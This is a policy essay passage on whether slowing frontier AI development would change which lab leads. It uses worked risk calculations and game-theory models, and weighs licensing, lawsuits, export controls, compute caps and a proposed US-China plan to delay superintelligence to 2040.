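Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present leader carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and a typical replacement carries 20%. A slowdown allows more safety work and cuts the risk by 30% whoever leads, to 7% for the present leader and 14% for the replacement. Let $c$ be the chance that the slowdown changes the leader. The slowdown lowers the total risk when

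$$7(1-c) + 14c < 10, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c < \frac{10-7}{14-7} \approx 43\%.$$

Someone can therefore accept the whole reshuffling argument and still support this slowdown, provided a change of leader is less likely than that limit. The table shows the limit under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Leader's risk | Replacement's risk | Cut from the slowdown | Slowdown helps if the chance of a changed leader is below |
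|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 20% | 30% | 43% |
| Much worse replacement | 10% | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Slowdown too short to help much | 10% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Replacement almost as careful | 10% | 12% | 30% | Any level |

In the last row, the slowdown lowers the risk even if another lab is certain to take the lead, because a replacement with a risk of 8.4% is safer than today's leader at full speed.

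A longer slowdown allows more safety work but gives rivals longer to catch up. Suppose the existential risk is 10% if the current leader stays ahead and 20% if a rival replaces it. Suppose also that slowing for one year cuts both risks by 15% of their value and carries a 10% chance of a new leader. Three years cut them by 30%, with a 35% chance of a new leader, and six years by 40%, with a 70% chance. The total risk is then 9.35% after one year, 9.45% after three and 10.2% after six. The six-year slowdown is therefore worse than no slowdown, which would leave the risk at 10% if the current leader stayed ahead.

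The weakest assumption in the starting example is that the present leader would keep its place if nobody slowed down. First place changed within weeks in autumn 2026. If the leader has a 30% chance of losing its place anyway, the risk without a slowdown is 13%, and the limit rises to

$$\frac{13-7}{14-7} \approx 86\%.$$

That is a serious problem for the reshuffling argument, but it doesn't refute it. In the autumn, the lead moved among three companies with similar safety grades, but a slowdown of several years could put a different kind of lab in front.

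The effect also depends on what the law requires. In the example, the slowdown cuts both labs' risk by the same proportion, but a law that forces a careless lab to do work a careful lab already does could cut the careless lab's risk by more. If the replacement's risk fell from 20% to 10% instead of 14%, the slowdown would help unless a change of leader was certain, and even then it would do no harm.

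### Laws that slow the careful most

Many restrictions instead fall mainly on the labs that need them least. Critics of slowing AI imagine a law that limits companies building AGI. It would apply to a lab that says it is building AGI and employs a team to make it safe, but could miss a lab whose chief executive calls AGI a fantasy and says the company is only making powerful tools, even if their models are equally dangerous.

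Voluntary standards slow only the labs that choose to follow them. When researchers invent a new safety test, worried labs adopt it and lose some time, while dismissive labs can ignore it. Better research produces more tests to adopt, so on this view, funding safety research without campaigning for laws could gradually give the lead to the least careful company. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't solve this problem.

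Requiring developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model can help or hurt careful labs, depending on what the licence requires. Suppose a careful lab tests each model for four months and a careless lab tests for one. A licence that requires three months of testing delays only the careless lab, by two months. But a licence that requires each lab to fix every danger it finds mostly delays the careful lab, because it searches more thoroughly and so finds more to fix.

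Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He thinks it should be illegal for the company to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. He is more hopeful about national rules of this kind than international ones, because governments already exist to solve problems that companies can't solve by themselves.

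Under such a system, the certifier's judgement would partly replace the chief executive's. That would make the leader's attitude less important, but only if the certifier can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Westover's objection that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case applies here too.

A lawsuit could slow the leading labs without any new law. On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

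The defendants are the five American companies most likely to lead. If the court stopped all of them, Meta and xAI couldn't overtake Anthropic while it was stopped, as they could if only the labs worried about risk paused. The lead would pass to a company outside the case, such as a Chinese lab or an American start-up.

The evidence is a bigger problem, because a chief executive who has spent years warning about extinction has given the plaintiffs much more to quote than one who has called such fears hysterical. The court could find the case stronger against Anthropic and OpenAI than against Meta, and an order against only those two would reward Meta for dismissing the risk. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers now have a reason to advise executives to say less about the danger.

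### Katja Grace's case for slowing down

The usual objection to a slowdown is that someone less careful will win the race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) questions whether it is a race. In one game she describes, two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds spends 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10. If that loss doesn't happen, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. The table shows one player's expected result.

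| | The other player builds | The other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Both players would prefer that nobody built. Each does best by copying the other, so if each expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to build.

The chance of disaster decides what kind of game this is. Call it $p$. With Grace's payoffs, building alone brings

$$-1 - 10p + 10(1-p) = 9 - 20p,$$

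which is worth doing when $p$ is below 45%. Against a player who builds, building brings $-1-10p$ and holding back brings $-10$, so building is better when $p$ is below 90%. Below 45% this is an ordinary arms race, and above 90% nobody should build even if the other player does.

If two labs disagree about $p$, their attitudes matter a great deal, because one dismissive lab is enough to make both build. A dismissive lab that puts $p$ at 5% will build whatever its rival does. A worried lab that puts it at 60% would hold back if its rival did, but will build because its rival will.

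A law can change this without persuading anyone. At 5%, the dismissive lab gains 8 units by building alone and 8.5 by building when its rival also builds. A penalty of 9 units for building would stop it in either case, and the worried lab could then safely hold back too.

Grace also thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to resist a valuable technology. She lists nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetic modification and human cloning among the technologies society has held back out of caution. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning, and as far as she knows they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

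These examples are good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can, but they are weaker evidence about AI, which already has large revenues and powerful customers. None of them shows that a slowdown would leave the most careful developers in the lead, and even a completely successful slowdown can change which developers lead.

In one of Grace's models, a careful player faces an opponent who puts everything into speed and nothing into safety. The careful player's safety work is worth half as much to the opponent as to the careful player. The careful player's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though it is then certain to lose the race, because the opponent wins with half the protection it needs. That is better than either player winning with none.

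On this model, a careful lab can reduce the risk without leading, but only if the winner uses its safety work. A rival that puts the danger at 5% might not bother, especially if the safety work makes its AI slower or more expensive. The leader's attitude therefore matters even when somebody else does the research, unless a law makes the leader use it.

### Chinese labs as the replacement

Opponents of an American slowdown usually name China as the country that would take the lead. President Trump rejects calls to slow AI largely because he sees AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

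How close China is depends on the measure. China's GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting security flaws, which suggests a gap of about eight months. That estimate applies only to this skill and only to models that outsiders know about.

The gap in computing power looks much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient. Comparing two data centres can't show the size of the gap between the two countries. But a shortage of computing power would hold China back more in training a new best model than in imitating an existing one.

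That fits the strategy some observers call "fast follow". In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes it as a plan to catch up with American chip production over about ten years. In the meantime, China would accept somewhat weaker models and compete on applications, where he thinks it is most likely to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that if the United States races to beat China, it could provoke China into racing too.

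A country that is behind in AI may also slow down when the leader does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argues that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours interview, July 2026). He says Chinese labs copy ideas that American labs publish or leak, and train their models on the output of American ones. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every American AI company.

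Even a partial effect can add a lot of time before China catches up. Suppose China is eight months behind, measured at the normal American pace. The table shows how long China would take to catch up under different invented assumptions.

| | China keeps its pace | China slows to three-quarters | China slows to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US slows to half speed | 16 months | 32 months | Never |
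| The US stops | 8 months | About 11 months | 16 months |

The United States could therefore slow down moderately for more than a year without losing its lead, but it probably couldn't stop completely for that long. Losing most of the lead would also be dangerous, as in the 2013 race model. Opponents of a slowdown by one country also expect China's dependence on American research to slow China mostly in the early years, when time is less valuable.

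It is harder to say whether a Chinese lab in the lead would be less careful. Chinese lab heads say relatively little about catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that they would be. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leadership doesn't take loss of control very seriously, but he is guessing from outside. China does regulate AI in its own way, and it once imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. If its government came to see superintelligence as a threat to its own power, it could order every Chinese lab to slow down. The government's attitude may therefore matter more than a lab chief's.

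### An agreement with China

In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries will share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. But they will go on competing, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. A month earlier, Bessent had said that the labs must take responsibility for their risks, according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026).

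An alert channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit how fast labs go. A slowdown would need a different kind of agreement, and Carlsmith explains why both countries might keep to one. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other one does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a good reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is far too much to accept for the sake of winning.

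Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and what each side expects of the other can decide the outcome. A government that assumes its rival will cheat may cause it to do so. Carlsmith adds that a country that doesn't believe in the danger isn't in a stag hunt, because it will rush whatever the other does and won't want an agreement.

Kokotajlo expects the United States to be harder to persuade than China because a country in the lead has more to give up, although he thinks Americans are more likely to take loss of control seriously. China's leaders may now think that waiting works in their favour. Once they realise they can't catch up, an agreement that stops the United States from winning becomes attractive even to those who don't fear AI.

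Several groups have worked out what such an agreement could contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train a model and restrict dangerous research. Because the countries don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and check what people use them for.

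### The plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a more detailed plan and leaves more room for progress. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the two governments delay it to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast, and its members put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work:

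1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They find the existing chips, using customer records and the size of the data centres. The group expects them to find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
4. Existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, go on training models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time.

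In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development once models were about as good as the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment. The group estimates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Supporters of this plan want other companies and countries to catch up. They don't think the world needs a careful lab with a long lead. According to Axios' *First look*, labs would have to publish everything about their research except the model weights. That would help careless labs as well as careful ones, but none could use the knowledge to go past the ceiling. While the deal held, it would hardly matter which company was slightly ahead or what its chief executive believed.

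It would matter a great deal if the deal collapsed, because more labs would be at the front, closer together and with far more chips than in 2026. The group proposes making the progress reversible. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or build its own new ones in third countries, where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. This would remove the extra chips, but labs would still have ten years of published research, so the present leaders wouldn't get their lead back.

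Another weakness is that the plan explains how to monitor computers in much more detail than how to decide what people may do with them. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedures for permitting or forbidding a particular use, short of destroying the other side's chips. If the two governments disagreed about whether a model was safe enough to justify a higher ceiling, the outcome would depend on their leaders' attitudes.

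A reader of the group's announcement worried that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model could run on ordinary hardware. In that case, tracking large data centres wouldn't help, and anyone could take the lead. The reader wanted limits on sharing research, but those limits would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### Which designs keep the order of the labs

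Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to match it. He suggests requiring labs to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training take up about half of that computing power today, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50%. He also thinks it would be fairly easy to enforce.

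The table compares this rule with the other designs.

| Design | Whom it slows | Order of the labs | Importance of the leader's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with a fixed minimum standard | Careless labs most, but only in countries with the law | Mostly the same at home; foreign labs gain | Smaller, if the regulator is competent |
| Fixed cap on training compute | Labs that have reached the cap | Followers draw level | Small until someone lifts the cap |
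| 20% limit on research compute | Every lab in the country | Mostly the same | Still large |
| Export controls on chips | Chinese labs | The same among US labs, with a longer lead over China | As large as before |
| The 2040 plan | Every lab in the countries that join | Level by design | Smallest, while the deal lasts |
| The November lawsuit | The five defendants, if it succeeds | Companies outside the case gain | Depends on who replaces them |

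The limit on research compute best preserves the labs' ranking. Suppose two labs have 100 and 80 units of computing power and each uses half for research. A 20% cap would cut their research compute from 50 and 40 units to 20 and 16, so the first lab would stay 25% ahead. A company with few customers would lose more, because it could no longer use nearly all its chips for research to catch up. The cap would provide more time, but it wouldn't make any lab more careful, and a reckless leader could still use its 20% recklessly.

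A fixed cap is worst for the leader. If the labs behind it are one, two and eight months back, all of them can reach the cap within a year. Careless labs gain most, since they catch up with the leader without having taken its precautions. When the cap ends, the labs start again tied, and in the 2013 model a leader with no lead can't take any precautions without falling behind. A government that wants a cap therefore needs to raise it gradually for everyone, as in the 2040 plan, or have strict safety rules ready for when it ends.

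Export controls apply by country, regardless of how careful a lab is, so they protect xAI from Chinese competition as much as they protect Anthropic. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't squander their advantage in computing power. Mark Zuckerberg wants something similar. Rendall and colleagues, writing in August 2026, quote him on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This agreement between the most worried lab and one of the least worried suggests that support for the policy depends little on fear of extinction.

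A longer lead over China would still give American labs more room to slow down, if they or their government chose to use it. But badly enforced chip controls could make a later agreement impossible. Kokotajlo points out that even the Chinese government may not know where smuggled chips are, so it might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove that it was complying. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.
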